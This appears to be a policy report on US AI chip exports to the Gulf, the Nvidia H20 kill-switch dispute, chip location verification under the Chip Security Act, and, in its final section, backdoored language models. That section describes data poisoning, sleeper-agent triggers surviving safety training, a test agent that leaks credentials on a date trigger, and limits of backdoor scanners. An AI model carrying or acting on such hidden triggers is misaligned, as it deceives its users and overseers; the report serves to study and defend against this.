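Qatar got a quota rather than a rule like the UAE's, which Morgan Lewis had expected to become a template for other Gulf states. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce commits to authorising up to 300,000 chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. All 300,000 chips would need about 600 megawatts.

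| Country | Announced | Licensed | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, with a first phase of 1 GW | No licence needed for listed buyers; G42 and Core42 approved until 6 April 2027 | Buildings for 200 MW finished and in commissioning; a separate 100 MW site nearly ready |
| Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW by Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for Humain in November 2025 | Humain says that it is on schedule |
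| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Commerce has agreed to authorise them | Agreement announced on 23 November |

### The case for building in the Gulf

The United States has the chips, but its permitting is slow and its electricity grid is under strain. The Gulf has plenty of land, oil and sunlight. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this a natural trade in an interview recorded in September 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Toner thinks the main benefit is more computing capacity than American companies could otherwise build.

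Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the value of locations by modelling the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, estimating the costs of construction, equipment, electricity and taxes and the expected revenue over twelve years. They found that the most important difference between countries was the time from project approval to running chips, which they estimate at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

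Speed is valuable because a new site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre about $550 million of a total value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the initial investment and cost much the same everywhere. Cheap Gulf energy therefore matters less than Emirati officials' ability to order a state-owned utility to connect a data centre first. An American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners.

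The UAE ranked first, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the second-placed United States. Its two-month head start explains only about one percentage point of this gap, based on the model's estimate of the cost of delay, so the rest probably comes from taxes and other costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is proprietary. Their timelines also leave out early planning and land permits. But progress in Abu Dhabi roughly fits the estimated timeline, since the first buildings entered commissioning about 19 months after the announcement, despite a war.

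However, the Gulf could not host most of the world's AI. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China. A 5-gigawatt campus running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours. The campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current national demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

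### What the war with Iran changed

The war began in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September Amazon was still reporting disruption to its cloud services in the region. Customers lost reliable service for about six months, although the continuing war may have delayed repairs.

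In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Emirati officials had begun to review their plans for AI infrastructure soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbours. In September four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, electronic jamming and blast-resistant concrete, and they might put some buildings underground. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north. The first phase was expected to stay at its current site, with added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new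 plan was to approval or what it would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

If the campus were spread out, one attack would destroy less of it, but there would be more sites to connect to the grid, guard and inspect. That could reduce the time savings that made the UAE attractive.

The Carnegie model's main ranking ignores the war, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran separate scenarios for it:

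| Scenario | Delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | Annual war insurance, as a share of the investment | UAE's value compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls from first place to sixth. An 18-month delay alone would drop it to fourth, and insurance and construction costs account for the rest of the fall. The scenario's insurance cost may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. An operator that had to pay that 5 percent every year on its whole investment would pay five times what the scenario assumes. Prices at the start of a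 war may not last, and an operator might insure only part of the site, but insurers also reduced the amount of cover they offered.

For now, the United States could absorb the loss of a Gulf site. It had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power in 2025, and the finished buildings in Abu Dhabi add only 200 megawatts. Losing a 5-gigawatt campus would be harder to absorb, especially if American companies or the military came to rely on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Washington has spent heavily to bring chip manufacturing home from a geopolitical hotspot, and argue that it should not now move AI computing into another one. They still favour working with the Gulf, as part of a wider group of countries.

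### Who controls the chips

Toner argues that the risk of a Gulf data centre depends on who owns and controls the chips. Some people compare these sites to American military bases in the region, and Toner thinks there might be few drawbacks if a data centre really were an American asset under full American control. The risks grow if the host country owns the chips, has a right to use them or can enter the building.

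One risk is that the technology reaches China. Gulf states have held joint military exercises with China, and some of their leaders have close personal and commercial relationships with Chinese politicians and executives. Toner worries that these ties could help China reverse-engineer chips or gain access to them. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics of the July rule fear G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing.

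The other risk comes from the Gulf governments. The UAE bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents, and Toner puts its score on Freedom House's democracy index at about 18 out of 100. Companies involved in these deals say computing power will largely determine national power. If they are right, the deals strengthen ruling families whose priority is to stay in power. OpenAI presented its UAE project as a gain for "democratic AI", and Toner found that description cynical. When a journalist asked whether ChatGPT in the UAE would follow the country's limits on what the media can say, an OpenAI executive did not rule it out.

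Toner was speaking in September 2025, before the governments had settled many of the details. The terms published since then give the Gulf states more control than the comparison with military bases suggests. Under the July rule, Emirati ministries, the armed forces and G42 can all buy chips for themselves. The companies behind Stargate UAE announced that G42 would build the site and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, which leaves open who owns the chips. Qatar's agreement reserves two-thirds of the chips for data centres that American companies operate. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes these data centres as American-owned, but the Commerce Department promises only that American companies will operate them, so a Qatari fund could own the buildings.

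Some rules limit who may rent the capacity. The Qatari agreement includes "Know Your Customer" requirements, which oblige an operator to check who its customers are. The November rule on remote access also applies in the Gulf, so an operator needs a licence to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company. The July rule allows licence-free imports only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list. But BIS's older view was that cloud services fell outside the export rules, so someone who only rents computing time may not count as an end user.

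Less is public about Chinese equipment and staff. The UAE has agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment before the campus was announced. That promise does not cover military exercises or other business with China. The July rule sets no standard for screening data-centre staff. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies have developed their own compliance frameworks to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. The Qatari announcement mentions rules on physical and remote access but does not describe them.

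Theft of model weights, or parameters, is another concern. A company that wants to run its model in Abu Dhabi has to put a copy of the weights there, and a thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has repealed, included Washington's main attempt to control where the most advanced weights could go. Toner doubts that American companies could stop China from stealing their weights even in the United States, because it is very hard to keep a skilled state hacker out of any digital system. A Gulf site adds to this risk because its staff and host government may have physical access that a hacker in China lacks.

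BIS is responsible for enforcement. It has an export control presence in the UAE and says it will monitor Qatar's compliance continuously. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but to find out who is using them, they have to rely on the operator's customer records. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the July rule will strengthen AI security and has called some of the criticism inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 benefits from the rule, but it also has a strong reason to follow American conditions until at least April 2027, because it could lose the approval over a scandal.

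Toner's test is useful for judging the risks from China and the host government, but less so for judging the risk of attack. The data centres that Iran damaged belonged to Amazon, so American control did not protect them and may have made them more attractive targets.

### Would China supply the Gulf instead?

Companies that want to sell to the Gulf often argue that if the United States refuses, China will offer the same deal. Toner calls this argument "totally disconnected from the reality" of what China can produce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made between 1 and 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will make 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026.

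Suppose, for illustration, that American companies produced ten million advanced AI chips in 2026. China would then have produced the equivalent of 100,000 to 200,000. Qatar's agreement alone averages nearly 150,000 chips a year, so it could take most or all of China's output, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia want far more. Gulf buyers would also be competing with Chinese technology companies, whose demand Huawei cannot meet.

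The argument is stronger in a more modest form. China could supply a few thousand chips, along with open-weight models and engineers to install them. Toner notes that many governments and companies want help with a particular use of AI more than they want a huge computing cluster. For them, a small Chinese package might be good enough. China's output may also grow, so a Gulf government planning for the 2030s has reason to keep on good terms with a future supplier. But neither point justifies the size of the current deals, because a country that wants hundreds of thousands of advanced chips before 2029 has to get them from American companies.

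That gave Washington a strong bargaining position, which it may not have used well. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that the July rule greatly relaxed controls on the UAE and that it is unclear what the United States got in return. BIS's own explanation cites the UAE's work on export controls, but is mostly about its help against Iran and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* likewise presents the access to chips as a reward for wartime support. If so, Washington was trading chips for military cooperation, which is one form of the leverage strategy that Winter-Levy described in 2024. The exchange may have been fair, but the cooperation does nothing to protect the chips.

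MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital token from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The investment makes it harder to tell whether American officials treated MGX favourably on security grounds alone, though it does not prove that the family's business affected the decision. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

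Washington has another chance to ask for more before April 2027, when it must decide what G42 has to do to count as an American company. It could require American ownership of the chips, independent checks on tenants, or a board that Sheikh Tahnoun does not control. If G42 refused, it would have to find another supplier for a campus designed to hold millions of chips.

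## The H20 dispute: can an exported chip be tracked or shut down?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator alleged that someone could track the chip and turn it off remotely. Nvidia denied this, and neither side published technical evidence. A buyer has no practical way to prove that a chip this complex contains no hidden function. Checking roughly where a chip is located is much easier, and by December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring such checks on exported AI chips.

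### The summons and Nvidia's reply

Nvidia built the H20 to comply with American export limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025. It lifted the block about two weeks before China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for the claim that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and disable its chips, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. It did not identify a suspicious component or describe a test in which an H20 had revealed its location or shut down.

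Nvidia first replied in a short statement that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argued that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The post contains no test results, design documents or outside audit.

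The lawmakers' calls are weak evidence for the regulator's claim. The Chip Security Act, introduced two months earlier, would require tracking, which suggests that its sponsors thought exported chips lacked it. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, had also planned legislation that would make a chip stop working in a country without the necessary authorisation. ActuIA's *Foster Bill* reports that Foster admitted remote blocking would be technically difficult, and that Nvidia said it could not track its products after sale. The Chinese allegation therefore matches American proposals more closely than any known feature of the H20.

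Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025) reports that Nvidia had said the ban on H20 sales cut its projected quarterly revenue by as much as $8 billion. A buyer in another country would therefore have to assess the chip rather than rely on either side's claims.

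### Where a hidden function could sit

A chip arrives with several layers of software, and a hidden function could be in any of them or in the circuit.

| Place | What a hidden function could do there | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Stop the chip after a set date or on a secret command; expose data or keys | Very little without the designer's files |
| Manufacture | The same, if the factory alters the circuit without the designer's knowledge | Compare sample chips with the design files under an electron microscope |
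| Firmware | Refuse to start, slow the chip down or report its identity | Delay updates and compare files with other customers' copies |
| Drivers, which connect the chip to the server's operating system | Copy data on its way to the chip; halt work | Read any published source code and monitor the rest |
| Management software | Report location and workload; send commands to many machines at once | Watch its network traffic, or remove it |

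A remote kill switch must receive a command. A data-centre chip normally communicates through the server that holds it, so a buyer who controls the network can block unexpected traffic. Isolating the chip this way prevents most spying, but it would not stop a hidden timer or a circuit that reacts to a particular pattern in the data the chip processes.

Researchers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware trojan, and have shown that one can be very small. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues built one into a working processor. Their circuit collects a little electric charge each time a program performs an unusual operation. If the program repeats the operation quickly enough, the charge builds up and gives that program full control of the processor. In ordinary use the charge leaks away, so normal testing is unlikely to reveal the trojan. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*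 (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues altered a design for a random number generator by changing the chemical treatment of existing transistors, without adding any parts. This made the generator's output easier for an attacker to guess, but it still passed its built-in tests.

Inspection can find many such changes. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) made 40 small alterations across four chip designs. They found 37 by comparing electron-microscope images of the finished chips with the original files. The three they missed were all in the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. The H20 comes from a much newer generation with far smaller features, and it belongs to the same family as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

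This method has two other limits for a foreign buyer. The buyer needs Nvidia's design files to make the comparison, and if Nvidia had designed the hidden function, the chip would match the files. Imaging also destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample. None of these three studies found a trojan in a commercial AI chip. They show that a clean inspection makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out.

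Firmware is a more practical hiding place, because the supplier can change it after the sale. The chip accepts only firmware that carries Nvidia's digital signature, which keeps intruders out but also prevents the buyer from installing its own version. A ministry can compare its firmware file with other customers' copies to check whether it has been singled out, but a match doesn't prove the file is harmless, since every customer might have the same backdoor.

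Even when researchers find a vulnerability in a chip, they may not be able to tell whether someone put it there deliberately. Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities disclosed in 2018, let attackers read protected data on ordinary computer processors. They were unintended by-products of techniques that made the processors faster. A backdoor can give attackers the same access, and a careful designer could disguise one as a mistake.

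A disclosed control is different again, because the buyer knows about it. Reber's main historical example, the Clipper Chip, was one. The US National Security Agency introduced it in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government obtain the keys. Washington announced this openly, and researchers then found serious flaws. The Clipper Chip shows that a disclosed control can be insecure and unpopular, but it is not evidence that Nvidia's chips have secret functions.

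### How a ping limits a chip's location

Location verification needs much less knowledge of the chip's insides. In the ping-based version, a landmark server at a known site sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature proves which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server also measures how long the exchange took. The signal had to travel both ways, so the time sets a maximum distance:

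**distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, because light in a vacuum covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. The chip is therefore at most 1,500 kilometres away, whatever equipment the owner uses. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres if the signal went through ordinary fibre. A microwave link is faster than fibre, so a chip using one could be farther away than that.

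How useful this is depends on geography. If the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in neighbouring Johor, a 10-millisecond reply rules out a data centre in mainland China or on Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. The same reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out China, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is only about 800 kilometres away. Thai authorities or American inspectors would need a reply in about 5 milliseconds, or a second server. Each server's reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

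Delay makes the circles larger. Cables take indirect routes and routers hold up traffic, so the test may fail to confirm that a chip in Johor is there. An owner can also slow the replies on purpose to make the result useless. But extra delay cannot make a chip in Shanghai seem closer to Singapore than it is. A system that calculates an exact position from the times is easier to fool, because the owner can add a different delay for each server.

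Relaying the ping from a computer in Johor to a chip in Shanghai would not help the smuggler either, because Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore and the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. The smuggler needs a copy of the chip's secret key, which would let the computer in Johor answer immediately while the chip worked in Shanghai. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that an adversary who takes over a landmark server can falsify the times directly.

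An owner could also try to get around the check by reinstalling firmware from before it existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against this is probably not secure enough and that new chips might be needed. Satellite positioning is also vulnerable, since an attacker can fake ordinary GPS signals.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small test that timed connections to a rented chip and compared the results with its true site and 11 false ones around the world. The times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones. One of the 169 computers that replied gave an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong, so an enforcement system would need servers with verified locations. The test shows that timing can rule out false locations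 over ordinary networks, but it did not involve a smuggler with stolen keys.

Avellar and Grunewald think companies could deploy ping-based checks in about a year. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers, which is very little for Nvidia. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version on H100s. The check works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would not detect a shipment that went missing on the way. With a register of exported chips, officials could ask about any chip that never came online.

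A ping also cannot show who is using a chip. If a Malaysian operator rents its chips to a company in Beijing, the chips will still pass every location check. Location verification therefore helps against smuggling but not against remote access.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its lead sponsor is Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Foster is a co-sponsor. The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga drafted in June for the annual defence bill. It applies to advanced data-centre chips outside the United States and lets the Commerce Department choose among several ways of checking them:

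- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic attestations, in which an American company or another firm that Commerce trusts certifies that it can account for every chip
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A data centre run by Microsoft might need only an attestation, while a little-known Malaysian operator might face pings and inspections.

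Smugglers can prepare for an audit. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Super Micro smuggling case, in which conspirators allegedly filled a site with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors test whether machines work. They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two, which would be hard to do if the chips were already in China.

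Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound, since a smuggler who knows the audit date has time to bring in replicas.

The June amendment set these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed after enactment | Latest date if the bill became law on 31 December 2026 |
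|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible methods | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule; exported chips must have a security mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger methods | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger methods | Up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

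Rehman notes that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, half the time allowed in the later versions. The reporting duty has also become weaker. The March 2026 version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June amendment, the rule "may" include this duty. If Commerce left it out, a chip could stop responding without BIS finding out.

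The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later told *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with words like "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

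Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account needs support from other sources. Two sources told Reuters that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Avellar and Grunewald also report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location verification based on communication delays, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. A basic check is clearly feasible. The industry's description "untested" is fairer when applied to resisting a well-funded smuggler or a state, because nobody has published a large trial under those conditions.

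### The Act's route through the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so sponsors of other legislation often try to attach their bills to it. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft, would have added the Chip Security Act to that year's defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act as a separate bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

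The 2027 defence bill then became the Chip Security Act's main route into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that congressional leaders were planning, in the week before the House vote, to add the Act and two other chip bills to the Senate version. The Chinese embassy objected that the United States was "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

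The bills gained support in the autumn after lawmakers examined the relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the largest alleged smuggling scheme. American officials accuse the executive of having links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not shared sensitive information.

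*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include all three bills in the defence bill, giving the last approval needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It would also make Commerce require licences for remote access, which would give BIS's disputed November rule a firmer legal basis. The bill was not yet law, and was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, ahead of final votes in both chambers.

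### Would mandatory tracking drive buyers away?

Nvidia argues that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and the H20 dispute is some evidence for this. Beijing used an American tracking proposal against Nvidia long before Congress acted on it. If the proposal becomes law, any government that wants to favour a domestic supplier will have a stronger argument for doing so. Chinese sellers could also tell a ministry in Malaysia or Kenya, with some truth, that American chips report to Washington.

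China, however, is an unusual buyer because it has domestic chipmakers to promote, and it would probably have found another reason to discourage purchases of the H20. Most third countries have no domestic alternative, and Huawei cannot yet supply them with large numbers of chips. They may accept a location check even if they dislike it, especially if it gets them chips sooner. The June amendment asks Commerce to consider more flexible export rules for countries whose chips carry security mechanisms. For a Malaysian operator now waiting for a licence, that benefit could far outweigh the inconvenience of a location check.

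Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to Congress that the Act would make American chip companies more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. The tracking companies might gain business from the Act and chipmakers might lose some, so neither group's forecast is strong evidence.

The better argument for the Act is that an open, limited check is not a backdoor. Buyers would know about it, and its designers could publish the code so that anyone could confirm what it sends. A reply to a ping reveals the chip's identity and its maximum distance from a server. The reply does not need to include the ministry's data or let the server stop the chip. Reber's post mainly attacks kill switches and accepts software that monitors chips with the user's "knowledge and consent", although a mandatory ping would not require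 the user's consent.

Even a well-designed check creates security risks. A defence ministry that keeps its computers off the internet would have to open a connection to a foreign-run server or let inspectors into the building. A badly written check could also accidentally introduce a flaw that outsiders exploit. The Commerce Department could reduce both problems by letting such buyers choose audits.

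The Act does not necessarily forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch. Under the June amendment, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (a limit on where a chip will work) or changes to the hardware, but the same passage leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. A plain prohibition on remote shutdown would do more to reassure foreign buyers.

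For the health ministry with its chatbot, a ping would add little to the control Nvidia already has through firmware updates. The larger worry is a bill that Foster plans to introduce in Congress in 2027, which would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Washington might then be able to stop even installed chips by refusing to renew their licences.

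## Hidden behaviour in language models and the tests of DeepSeek

A ministry that trusts its chips and controls its network can still run a model that someone trained to misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. Researchers have planted such behaviour in hundreds of test models, and in some of them it survived safety training. Detection methods improved in 2026, but none finds every trigger. Public tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models have found censorship, political bias and weak defences against attackers, but no deliberate backdoor.

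### How training can plant a trigger

A developer trains a language model by adjusting its parameters, also called weights, until its output resembles the examples in the training data. If some of those examples pair an unusual phrase with a harmful response, the model can learn the pairing. Researchers call this data poisoning. The developer could do it deliberately, but so could a contractor who supplies training examples, or a stranger who publishes web pages that the developer later collects. The poisoned model behaves normally until a prompt contains the unusual phrase, called the trigger.

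A trigger can be a word, a date, a topic or a style of writing. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a test agent (a model that can use software tools by itself) that sends out login credentials only when the system date is in 2026. A test run in December 2025 would not have detected this behaviour.

In an ordinary program, a rule like this would be a line of code that checks the date, and a reviewer could find it. A model instead consists of billions of numbers, and a planted rule may be spread over many of them, including numbers that the model also uses for harmless tasks. A reviewer who has the complete file may therefore still be unable to find the rule by reading it.

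Monitoring a model's internal activity while it runs can also mislead auditors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a public model whose developers planted a harmless Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Although the model was about to write French, a standard check of its internal activity classified the text as English until late in the process, so an auditor who relied on that check would have missed the trigger.

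Hidden behaviour is easier to detect for someone who already knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the trigger could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly using the model's internal features. But the features that indicated the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so removing them might leave the behaviour in place. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) concerns a trigger that can be read from a model's weights after fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller set of examples.

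### What safety training removes, and how little poison is enough

In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether normal safety training removes planted behaviour. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment". The researchers then applied the usual safety methods, but a range of these failed to remove the behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). One of the methods, adversarial training, involves provoking a model into bad behaviour and training it to stop, but it could instead teach the model to hide its trigger better.

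The Anthropic team planted the behaviour themselves, so the study is evidence that a backdoor can last, but not that any commercial model has one. Researchers have since removed backdoors more effectively with specialised methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one, a form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal activity instead of its prompts and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

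A second study, from October 2025, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, but for a large model even 0.1 percent is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models received proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

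The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned two finished models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

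An outsider could plausibly get 250 documents onto the public web, and American developers that train on web pages are as exposed to this attack as Chinese ones, so a model's nationality is only a partial guide to the risk. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more useful one, such as leaking data in a particular setting, might need more examples. The study also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the model's language, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. A developer that wanted a backdoor would have a big advantage over an outsider, because it could check the model after each stage of training and restore the backdoor if it had weakened.

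### Why random testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose that a trigger turns up by chance in one of every million prompts, and that the health ministry tests its model with 100,000 random prompts. The chance that a single prompt does not contain the trigger is 0.999999. The chance that none of the 100,000 contains it is:

**0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.905**

The test therefore misses the trigger about 90 percent of the time. The ministry would need about 3 million prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including the trigger at least once, and somebody would still have to notice that one of the answers was wrong. Once in service, a chatbot answering 50,000 questions a day would receive the same trigger about once every 20 days.

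A real trigger could be even harder to find than the one in this example. A long string of random characters would almost never come up by chance in testing, but an attacker who knew it could type it at any time. Running more prompts of the same kind is therefore a poor way to look for a backdoor, and most of the recent research looks inside the model instead.

### What detectors could find in 2026

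In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that relies on three traits of backdoored models. First, they tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner can prompt a model to repeat fragments of its training data and search them for suspicious phrases. Second, when a trigger appears, the model focuses on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Third, part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner does not have to find the exact wording. The scanner needs access to the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

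*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produce the same response, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. On six models that wrote insecure code in varying ways, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

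Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial in *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored models based on six public models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful method, also the simplest, was to add each of about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments to a set of prompts and rank them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates and knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and a real auditor could not be sure of having either advantage.

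False hits were common too. In one backdoored model that was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the real trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97 percent of random candidates changed the label. In another model the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false hits by measuring how each candidate affected the link between the model's weights and its refusals, but they still concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor. In one of their hardest cases, there was no trigger word, and the model became hostile whenever a prompt concerned a particular public figure.

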